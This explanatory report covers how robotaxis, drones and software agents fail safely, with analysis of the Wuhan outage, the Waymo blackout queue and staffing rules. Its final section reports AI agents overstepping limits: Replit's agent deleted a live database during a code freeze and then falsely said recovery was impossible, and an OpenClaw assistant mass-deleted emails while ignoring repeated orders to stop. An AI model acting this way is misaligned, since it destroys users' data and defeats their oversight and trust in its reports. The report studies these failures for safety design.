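On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Police said nobody was injured, although online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped taxis.

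One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Lu called customer service repeatedly but got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

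Other passengers' waits for help varied. One told a Chinese newspaper that a person answered the emergency button within seconds and let him get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger, in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), described an emergency button that kept disconnecting and more than 20 calls to customer service before anyone answered.

Police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without citing an official source, that lost communication triggered a programmed stop. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

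The cars met the wording of J3016 because they were stable and stopped. Whether they met the Stanford commentary's stricter test depends on why they stopped. If Zhu is right, the cars were mechanically sound and the roads were open, so a working driving system should have taken them out of traffic. Lu's account supports this, since his car could drive off the carriageway after someone or something responded to the emergency call. But it is one account of one car, and the response may have restored whatever had failed.

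The Wuhan outage led regulators to stop issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles across mainland China, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The pause lasted months. Permits were in force again by July 23, according to San Vicente's (2026) *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. Tessier's (2026) *Robotaxis en Chine* describes a new test license in Shenzhen for the driving-software company Momenta. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in early August. FintecDaily describes a limited restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded center.

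### Aircraft cannot simply stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down. If a drone's pilot on the ground loses the control link, the aircraft therefore needs a route to follow, with a planned end. The crew programs this route before takeoff and updates it during the flight. Details differ between aircraft, but a typical lost-link procedure goes like this:

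1. The aircraft detects that it has received no valid signal for a set time.
2. It changes the code that its transponder sends to air traffic controllers. In the United States, 7400 means a lost link.
3. It climbs or turns to improve its chance of regaining the signal, then flies to a holding point.
4. It circles there while the crew tries to reconnect.
5. If the link does not return before fuel runs low, it flies to a place the crew chose in advance for landing or ending the flight.

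Controllers who know the route can keep other aircraft away from it. A stopped car gives other drivers no such notice.

The procedure protects an aircraft from the loss of its link, but not necessarily from other failures. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection was using to watch the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to a control console that locked up. The pilot switched control to a second console, which the camera operator normally used. One lever on that console usually adjusted the camera, but it controlled the engine's fuel once the console was flying the aircraft, and it was in the position that cut the fuel off. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before switching, but he didn't, and the engine stopped.

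The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link procedure, in which it should have climbed to 15,000 feet and followed its programmed route. Without engine power it could not climb, and it sank out of the ground antenna's line of sight, so the crew could not regain control. To save battery power, the aircraft had also switched off equipment that included its transponder. The crash injured nobody.

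The Safety Board blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. But every step of the lost-link plan assumed a working engine, so the pilot's attempt to put the aircraft in a safe state only cut him off from it. The Cruise car's maneuver had a similar weakness, since it assumed nobody was under the car. A vehicle should check that it can carry out a fallback before starting one.

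### How to measure safe stopping

No single number captures how well a fleet stops. Five measures cover most of what matters, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a safe state | From the start of the problem to the final stop | Harm done on the way |
| Share of stops in a live lane | Unplanned stops in a lane open to traffic ÷ all unplanned stops | How long each one lasts |
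| Time in a live lane | Total minutes that vehicles stand there | The speed and volume of traffic |
| Secondary collisions | Crashes that a stop causes, per 1,000 stops | Near misses, and injuries to passengers who get out |
| Blocked emergency vehicles | Number of cases, and minutes of delay in each | Crews that chose another route |

The first measure would make the Cruise maneuver look like a success, because the car reached its final stop in under nine seconds. A company that rewarded speed alone would have encouraged that maneuver. Timing also needs to start when the problem begins, not when the software detects it, or a car that is slow to detect a fault will score too well.

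The second and third measures can rank fleets differently. Suppose two fleets each make 1,000 unplanned stops. The first leaves 50 cars in live lanes for two minutes each, or 100 minutes in all. The second leaves 10 there for 40 minutes each, or 400 minutes in all. The second fleet has a smaller share of stops in live lanes, at 1% against 5%, but four times the exposure to traffic.

US federal data are of limited use for this purpose. Companies must report certain crashes under a standing order from the road-safety regulator. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,493 of these crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The analysts recorded whether each vehicle was stopped, turning or slowing before the crash. But "stopped" can describe a car at a red light as well as one stranded on a bridge, and a stranded car that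 nobody hits doesn't appear in crash data.

The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) fills much of this gap. It has fields for the location, the speed limit, how long the vehicle was immobile, what the company tried before sending someone, and how it removed the vehicle. Separate codes identify vehicles that blocked emergency vehicles or a responders' station, stopped on rail tracks, interfered with an active emergency, or were part of an event involving several vehicles. With the duration and the speed limit, a regulator can distinguish a two-minute stop on a side street from an hour-long stop on a fast road.

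### Planning the stop before trouble starts

A car can best look for a stopping place while everything still works. It can keep a list of places it could reach if a sensor, a computer or the network failed in the next few seconds, much as a drone carries its lost-link route. Before it enters a tunnel or an elevated road with no shoulder, it can check whether the next stretch has any such place. If not, it can take another route, or at least make sure its equipment and connection are working properly before it continues. It has to update the list as traffic changes, because a parking bay that was free a minute ago may now be full.

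A vehicle's fallback plan fails if the fault that triggers it also disables it. J3016 describes a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition, and another that switches to a spare computer. Such backups protect best against faults in a single component. They protect less against a shared software error, since the spare computer may make the same mistake. The Stanford commentary adds the principle that a car without a backup is still expected to reach the place that a better-equipped one would.

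The network needs particular care because remote assistance depends on it, and even a working connection adds some delay. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk manoeuvre* notes that a car under remote driving has to start a stopping maneuver if its connection becomes too poor, since otherwise nobody is in control. A car that only receives advice doesn't need to stop in the middle of the road when it loses its connection. It can finish the trip if it meets nothing it can't handle, or use its own sensors and a stored map to park. Because the connection can fail, the passenger's emergency button shouldn't depend on the same servers and network connection as the driving system.

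After a collision, checking that it is safe to move matters more than moving quickly. If the Cruise car had stayed still until a worker had looked at the video, it would probably not have dragged the woman. An industry group, AVSC (2025), has since published a best practice for the moments right after a crash, which aims to limit further injuries and secondary crashes. Staying still can't be an absolute rule, though, because a car on a railway crossing or next to a fire may need to move at once.

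### Rules in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require them to carry out a minimal risk maneuver when they cannot safely continue. German law is more specific about lost connections, and since 2021 has required a driverless vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if the radio link to its human supervisor breaks. That condition must give other people the greatest possible safety in the given traffic, so braking on the spot would often be a poor way to comply. The United Nations is preparing a worldwide regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* shows that governments and manufacturers were still proposing changes to the draft in December 2025.

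In the United States, the federal reporting order requires companies to report crashes to regulators but doesn't specify where a car should stop. States can impose their own conditions through permits, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

China has gone furthest toward a detailed national rule. On July 30, 2026, four months after the Wuhan outage, it approved a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, effective July 1, 2027. According to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the standard specifies when a vehicle must start a minimal risk maneuver and how it must perform the maneuver. The standard also requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver.

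A June draft standard addressed the problem that many people suspect occurred in Wuhan. According to the July commentary, a vehicle whose connection is unstable or whose remote assistance has failed would have to complete a reasonable maneuver using its own systems. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the draft would bar Level 4 vehicles from relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. New models would have to comply from the day the standard takes effect, while manufacturers of already approved models would have until August 1, 2028.

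## What happens when many machines ask for help at once?

Even a car that waits in a safe place needs someone to answer it. One remote worker can serve dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. On December 20, 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars were driving in San Francisco during a blackout, and many of them needed help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers.

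Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, though that figure doesn't show how long each car waited. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

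Most of the timeline comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. One is by Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
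| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to call cars back because its own buildings have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders. |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, the dispatcher is still on hold. |
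| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars. |

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records don't fit this account well, since a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. The backlog probably explains the worst problems that evening, but not every blocked street.

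Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The company had some warning of this weakness. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls without getting an effective response, and the mayor had stepped in then too.

### How many cars stopped?

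Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages, and one car could stop several times. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is wrong to describe "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes.

The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop, and its count includes some cars that were merely stuck in traffic. The count also leaves out waits under two minutes, so it is a poor measure of how many cars were waiting for an answer at dark signals.

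More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage, since 4% of the 1,593 stoppages is about 64. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

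The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

Waymo released its figures reluctantly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative at a January 9 conference declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the count three weeks later. At a city hearing on March 2, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. SFCTA adds that Waymo withheld its ratio of remote workers to cars, although The Voice of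 San Francisco reports that the questioning established that there were about 70 such workers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

The most important missing data is how long each stop lasted. The cars stood still for a total of 66 hours if each of the 1,593 stops lasted two and a half minutes, but 1,062 hours if each lasted 40 minutes.

### Whose failure was it?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts at first suspected the blackout had disabled the cellular network and cut the cars off from their helpers. Koopman, the safety specialist who analyzed the Cruise accident, instead told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as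 the trouble began.

Waymo's later account supports his point about the shortage of help. But the software also contributed, because its rule made the cars ask for help. That precaution suited a small fleet, but it put a serious demand on the helpers once 829 cars could use it in one afternoon. Someone at Waymo needed to notice this and change the rule before the lights went out, so this too was partly a failure of management.

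### How a queue works

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, grew out of work on telephone exchanges. In 1917, the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula that call centers still use when deciding how many people to employ.

The calculation uses the number of helpers, N, the arrival rate (requests per minute), and the handling time (minutes a helper spends on each request). Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time gives the load, A, which is the average number of helpers at work. If 6 requests arrive per minute and each takes one minute, the load is 6.

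Six helpers could manage this if the requests came exactly ten seconds apart and each took exactly a minute. But requests come in clumps, so a center with only six helpers would fall further and further behind. Erlang's formula, known as Erlang C, gives the chance that a request has to wait:

chance of waiting = W ÷ (S + W)

where

W = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (N − 1)!

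Each term of S corresponds to a number of busy helpers, from none to all but one, and W corresponds to all of them being busy. The mean wait, counting the requests that don't wait at all, is

mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (N − A)

With 10 helpers and a load of 6, W is 41.7 and S is 369.6. The chance of waiting is 41.7 ÷ 411.3, or about 10%. The mean wait is 0.101 × 60 ÷ 4, or 1.5 seconds. The table shows what happens as the same 10 helpers receive more requests.

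| Requests per minute | Share of helpers' time in use | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 41% | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 83% | 99 seconds |

Increasing requests from 6 to 9, a 50% rise, makes the mean wait 26 times as long. Helpers' idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees them idle 40% of the time may be tempted to cut their number.

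At 10 requests a minute or more, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing, but simple arithmetic can estimate the wait. If 20 requests a minute arrive for half an hour, the helpers receive 600 requests and answer 300. The last car to ask has the other 300 ahead of it and waits about 30 minutes.

When the surge ends and arrivals return to 6 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 4 requests a minute, so the helpers need another 75 minutes to clear it. About 70% of all the waiting happens in that period. Cars that ask for help then also have to join the queue, even if they have nothing to do with the original emergency.

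### Why the formula fails in an emergency

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. If independent requests average 6 a minute, a minute with 20 or more should happen about once every four and a half months, and thirty such minutes in a row practically never. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. The Wuhan outage also stopped many cars together, probably through a shared fault. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will badly underestimate such events.

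Requests also take longer to handle in an emergency. A helper may have to work out whether a police officer is directing traffic, or find a path around other stranded cars. If the handling time in the example rises from one minute to two, the load at the ordinary 6 requests a minute becomes 12, which is more than ten helpers can handle, even though requests are arriving no faster than usual.

The waiting cars can then cause further requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking one another. Waymo also lists yielding behind another stationary vehicle as a possible reason for the stoppages. A helper who answers a car in the middle of such a jam accomplishes nothing, because the car can't move until the one in front does. The blocked car may soon need help again.

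Suppose we change the example so that every 100 waiting cars cause one extra request per minute. With 300 cars waiting, the helpers shorten the queue by only 1 car a minute instead of 4. The queue shrinks faster as it gets shorter, but clearing it takes 139 minutes instead of 75. With more than 400 cars waiting, the queue keeps growing even if the power is back and every other car is behaving normally. At that point the company has to take cars off the road or find more helpers.

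Smith also suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can cause worse delays than a shortage of helpers alone would. He offers this as speculation about Waymo, based on a weakness he has seen in the industry.

### How many machines can one person support?

If a robot runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, a helper can serve at most 21 robots, going from one to the next without a pause. Robotics researchers call this upper limit the fan-out. It is too optimistic for planning because it assumes that no two robots need help at the same time.

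Published staffing ratios differ enormously. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a national system of remote support modeled on air traffic control, and calculated that one remote worker could replace 14,840 human drivers if 10% of vehicles were driverless. Waymo had about one worker on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because most people drive for only a small part of the day. Still, a ratio as high as the first leaves almost no spare capacity. If 1% of the vehicles replacing those 14,840 drivers requested help in the same minute, one worker spending a minute on each would need nearly two and a half hours to answer them all.

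Delivery robots in Seoul are a more modest case. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. The figures come from an announcement by the operating company, Woowa Brothers, not an independent study. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which now gives operators a task when a robot needs help, so they no longer watch every robot continuously.

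Human interventions per delivery also fell, to about one-eighth of their initial level, while the number of robots per operator rose roughly eightfold. If each robot makes about as many deliveries per hour as before, an operator handles about as many interventions as at the start, and most of the gain comes from robots needing less help.

The headline is misleading because the 99.2% is a share of distance traveled, not of journeys. On a 2-kilometer trip, the other 0.8% is 16 meters, about the width of a street. A robot could need help at one crossing on every delivery and still reach 99.2%.

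The ratio of robots to helpers doesn't determine the wait on its own either. Suppose each robot asks for help about once every 33 minutes, and each request takes a minute. With 200 robots and 10 helpers, the mean wait is the 1.5 seconds calculated earlier. With 20 robots and one helper, the formula gives a mean wait of 90 seconds at the same ratio, because nobody else can step in when that helper is busy. A large shared team is far more efficient on an ordinary day, but it has no such advantage when the whole fleet asks at once.

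### Testing the remedies

The surge of 20 requests a minute is a useful test of the remedies proposed by Waymo, its critics and city officials. The table shows the effect of each remedy if it works as intended.

| Remedy | Longest wait | Queue gone, counting from the start of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | After 105 minutes |
| 15 extra helpers from minute 10 | 5 minutes | After 30 minutes |
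| Early suspension at minute 10, with requests back to 6 a minute | 10 minutes | After 35 minutes |
| Cars make 55% fewer requests | Mean of 40 seconds | No lasting backlog |

**Surge staffing.** At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more people in an emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. The example shows how much extra staff can help and how quickly they must start. A company can't train 15 people in ten minutes, so they must already be qualified and on call, perhaps doing other work in the same building.

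Mahmood also objected to relying on workers in the Philippines during a local emergency. Their distance could be an advantage, because a blackout or earthquake in San Francisco does not cut power in Manila or keep workers there from reaching their desks. But distant workers depend on the network connection to the cars and may know less about the city.

**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. It changes who waits without reducing the total wait. Suppose 5% of the cars in the surge are blocking an ambulance, a bus or a line of other cars. Ten busy helpers together finish a request every six seconds on average, so if these cars go to the front of the queue, they wait about seven seconds instead of up to half an hour. The other cars wait only slightly longer.

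Knowing which cars are urgent is difficult. A car may not recognize an ambulance stuck behind it, and the dispatcher who does know may be on hold. To clear a jam, a triage system also has to treat the cars in it as a group and start with the one at the front. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a system for setting priorities, but the public accounts of the hearing don't explain how it ranks the cars.

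If 300 cars are waiting at 40 intersections, a helper could look at each intersection once and send the answer to every car there. Ten helpers would then need about four minutes instead of 30. Waymo can now also mark a whole region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, said cars that receive this message "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

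Sending one answer to many cars is efficient, but a mistake in it would reach them all. The safest message explains only why the traffic light is out and leaves each car to check the crosswalk for pedestrians.

**Asking for fewer needless confirmations** does best in the table because it stops the queue from forming. It also follows from the earlier threshold for asking, h − c/L, because c includes the delay. The delay is a few seconds on an ordinary afternoon, but in a surge it may be half an hour stopped in an intersection with an ambulance behind. As c rises, the threshold falls, and the car should decide more cases itself. To apply the rule properly, a car needs the current queue length.

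The value of the confirmations depends on how often workers answered "wait." If they did so once in 1,000 requests, the checks would have prevented very few mistakes, but if they did so once in ten, dropping the checks would be reckless. Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include this figure, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the company gave up by letting its cars cross more decisively.

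**Early suspension.** Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after requests surged, and almost three hours after power cuts at its own facilities led it to recall some cars. At the hearing, its staff said the company had waited because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because PG&E had been too optimistic about when the power would return. The first reason is fair, since the blackout had also disrupted the city's trains and a canceled ride could have stranded someone.

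The table makes suspension look better than it is, because a suspended car still has to drive to a parking place or depot, often through more dark intersections, and may ask for help on the way. The city received its largest number of reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended service. Suspension only works if it starts while the helpers can still deal with the returning cars. Waymo has added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should make an earlier decision possible. The alert only helps if someone has the authority to act on it and has decided in advance how many requests are too many.

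All these remedies also affect the quality of the help, because people facing a long queue may rush their answers. A company that measures only its helpers' response times could easily miss this.

### California's rules on response times

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, and the provisions on emergency response took effect on July 1. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* requires companies with Level 4 or 5 vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds to certify, among other things, that:

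- They have a telephone line for emergency officials, and staff pick up within 30 seconds.
- An official standing near a vehicle can reach a remote worker through its two-way voice device within 30 seconds.
- Remote workers can immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Within two minutes of an electronic message from emergency officials, they direct their fleet to leave or avoid the area it marks.

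The workers who take these calls must know the vehicle's situation, so a company can't comply by having a receptionist take messages.

The 30-second limit for the telephone line is not very demanding. The city's 31 calls took 156 minutes over about five hours, an average of roughly 0.5 calls in progress at a time. Under the Erlang C queueing model, three people answering only that line would have picked up about 98% of the calls without a wait. Calls cluster in an emergency and other callers may have been using the line, so a real company would need more than three people, but they would still be a small expense for a fleet of thousands of cars.

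But the rules set no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves, and those requests caused the backlog. A company could pick up every call from a dispatcher within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited half an hour for an answer. Similarly, the two-minute rule covers how quickly the company sends the instruction to leave, not how quickly the cars go, and a car stuck behind another can't follow that instruction.

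In its February filing, SFMTA also urged the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises with local agencies to test them. Cummings and Koopman likewise want extra permit conditions for companies whose fleets pass a certain size. Their reasoning fits how queues grow, because doubling the number of cars doubles the requests that one blackout can cause and leaves the same helpers more than twice as far behind. In the example, doubling the rate to 40 requests a minute would raise the number of cars waiting after half an hour from 300 to 900.

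The new rules let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reduce the number of cars a company operates in an area, or its hours of operation, if there is a safety problem. The department could use this power to limit a fleet to the size its helpers can support. To do so before the next blackout, it would need to know how many requests the cars make and how long they wait for an answer.

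## How can a software agent wait for an answer without doing harm?

A stopped program can be in the way, just as a stopped car takes up part of the road. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course, divides an agent's state into what it believes and what it has changed in the outside world. Pausing the program freezes only its beliefs, while its changes stay in place, finished or not, and everyone else carries on around them.

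A pause can therefore do harm in several ways:

- The agent has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into the other.
- It has locked a customer's record, so an employee on the phone can't correct the address.
- It asks whether to accept a hotel rate that ends at midnight, and the user replies at breakfast.
- It has started a second program that deletes old files, and that program keeps running.
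- It asks whether to order four chairs, and the shop raises the price before the user agrees.

An agent that pauses safely still has to stay paused and then resume properly. It can act before the answer arrives, treat silence as consent, forget that someone told it to wait, or resume with outdated information. These faults need different remedies. For example, a lock on dangerous commands stops an agent from acting early, but doesn't help if the situation has changed since the user approved the action.

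### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025) and the project was under a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025).

SaaStr reports losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters and ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. This is a clear case of acting before the answer, because the agent was required to show its plan and wait but did neither.

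SaaStr thinks the biggest problem was that the agent was developing the app on the same database that held the live data. The model was warned to hold back, but nothing in the software forced it to. Replit then began giving each app separate development and live databases, and by default the agent can use only the development one. It also added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze, and separating the databases looks like the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

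After the deletion, the agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and SaaStr got its data back. Anyone dealing with an agent's mistake should check the backups personally and not rely on what the agent says about them.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an assistant running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a conversation that has grown too long for the model with a summary. Yue says her instruction got lost in the process.

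The assistant began deleting emails in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. By 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop, but the assistant kept going until she ran to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the assistant deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

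Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which could list, read and delete emails. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval before making them. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

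The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of these (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the instruction (37%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

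Stronger models also lose instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave leading models of early 2026 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to learn what it was building, but an instruction to wait may exist only in the conversation.

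This loss may not show up in test scores. For the two models that could hold the longest conversations, compacting more often made no measurable difference to how well they did the tasks.

Wang and colleagues propose extracting such instructions, storing them separately and attaching them to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries preserved an average of 17%. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that adds its standing rules back after every compaction, but doesn't test how well this works. Even 90% is too low for an inbox of irreplaceable emails. Because "prompts aren't enforcement," as VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, writes, the software should also refuse to run a delete command without a recorded approval.

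A person also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model reading a message. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a research agent in which an ordinary message waits until the agent reaches a safe point in its work, while a stop signal immediately cuts off the model and any programs it has started. Yue typed her orders into the chat, so they were ordinary messages.

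### A customer database, halfway moved

Suppose the bakery's agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system in batches of 500. It has finished ten batches and written 200 records of the eleventh when it finds two customers with the same email address. The new system allows only one account per address. The two records may belong to one person who signed up twice or to a couple who share an inbox. The bakery's owner would know, but it is Friday evening and she has gone home.

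Before it waits, the agent should do the following:

1. Undo the unfinished batch. It deletes the 200 new records, so the new system holds exactly ten complete batches, and it unlocks the customer table.
2. Stop what it has started. A separate program is sending welcome emails to customers who have been moved. The agent stops it and notes who has already received one, because it can't take an email back.
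3. Keep the old system running. The shop goes on taking orders there, and the agent makes sure that a log records every change.
4. Look for the same problem elsewhere. Reading records changes nothing, so the agent checks all 10,000, finds 80 such pairs and asks about them in one message.
5. Save its place. It stores the number of finished batches, the email list, the question, the 80 pairs as they looked on Friday, and the rule that it may not merge accounts without approval.

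On Monday, the owner replies that all 80 pairs are duplicates and the agent should merge them. Before resuming, the agent checks the log and finds that 35 customers changed their details over the weekend. It had already moved the records of 20 of them, so it copies those 20 again. One customer in a pair now has a different email address. Her account no longer conflicts with the other one and may belong to a different person, so the agent leaves that pair alone and asks again.

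The agent then merges the other 79 pairs, keeping the original records in case the owner was wrong about one. It starts the eleventh batch from the beginning and sends a welcome email only to customers who haven't had one.

### Saving and restoring the agent's place

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's progress. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use one in a program that reviews company policy questions. The program drafts an answer, scores the risk, saves its state and pauses if the risk is high. When a human reviewer replies, it continues from the saved state. Without the checkpoint, a paused case could never finish. The paper's examples run, but they are meant to guide developers and don't test performance.

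IdeaHorizon's agent saves its conversation and files before it asks its question, so a person can't approve work that a crash has erased. When the agent resumes, it loads the current rules and permissions rather than the ones that applied when it stopped. The paper reports no benchmark of these measures.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) includes a test of recovery. When a connection dropped but the job survived, agents that could resume the call recovered and those that couldn't did not, in all 72 matched pairs. When the program lost its memory, all the agents with state saved elsewhere recovered, and only those. The result is nearly true by definition, but it shows that a developer needs both resumable calls and state saved outside the program.

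*ResearchGym* (2026) describes research runs of 12 to 24 hours in which Claude Code's resume function did not work reliably. OpenAI's Codex sometimes started a new conversation without reporting an error. An agent that starts over this way may have no record of having asked a question.

Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy good work. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a checkpoint includes the code, files, conversation and connected databases. If the bakery restored Friday's copy of its live database, it would lose the weekend's orders. Restoring the conversation could erase an instruction the owner gave after the checkpoint.

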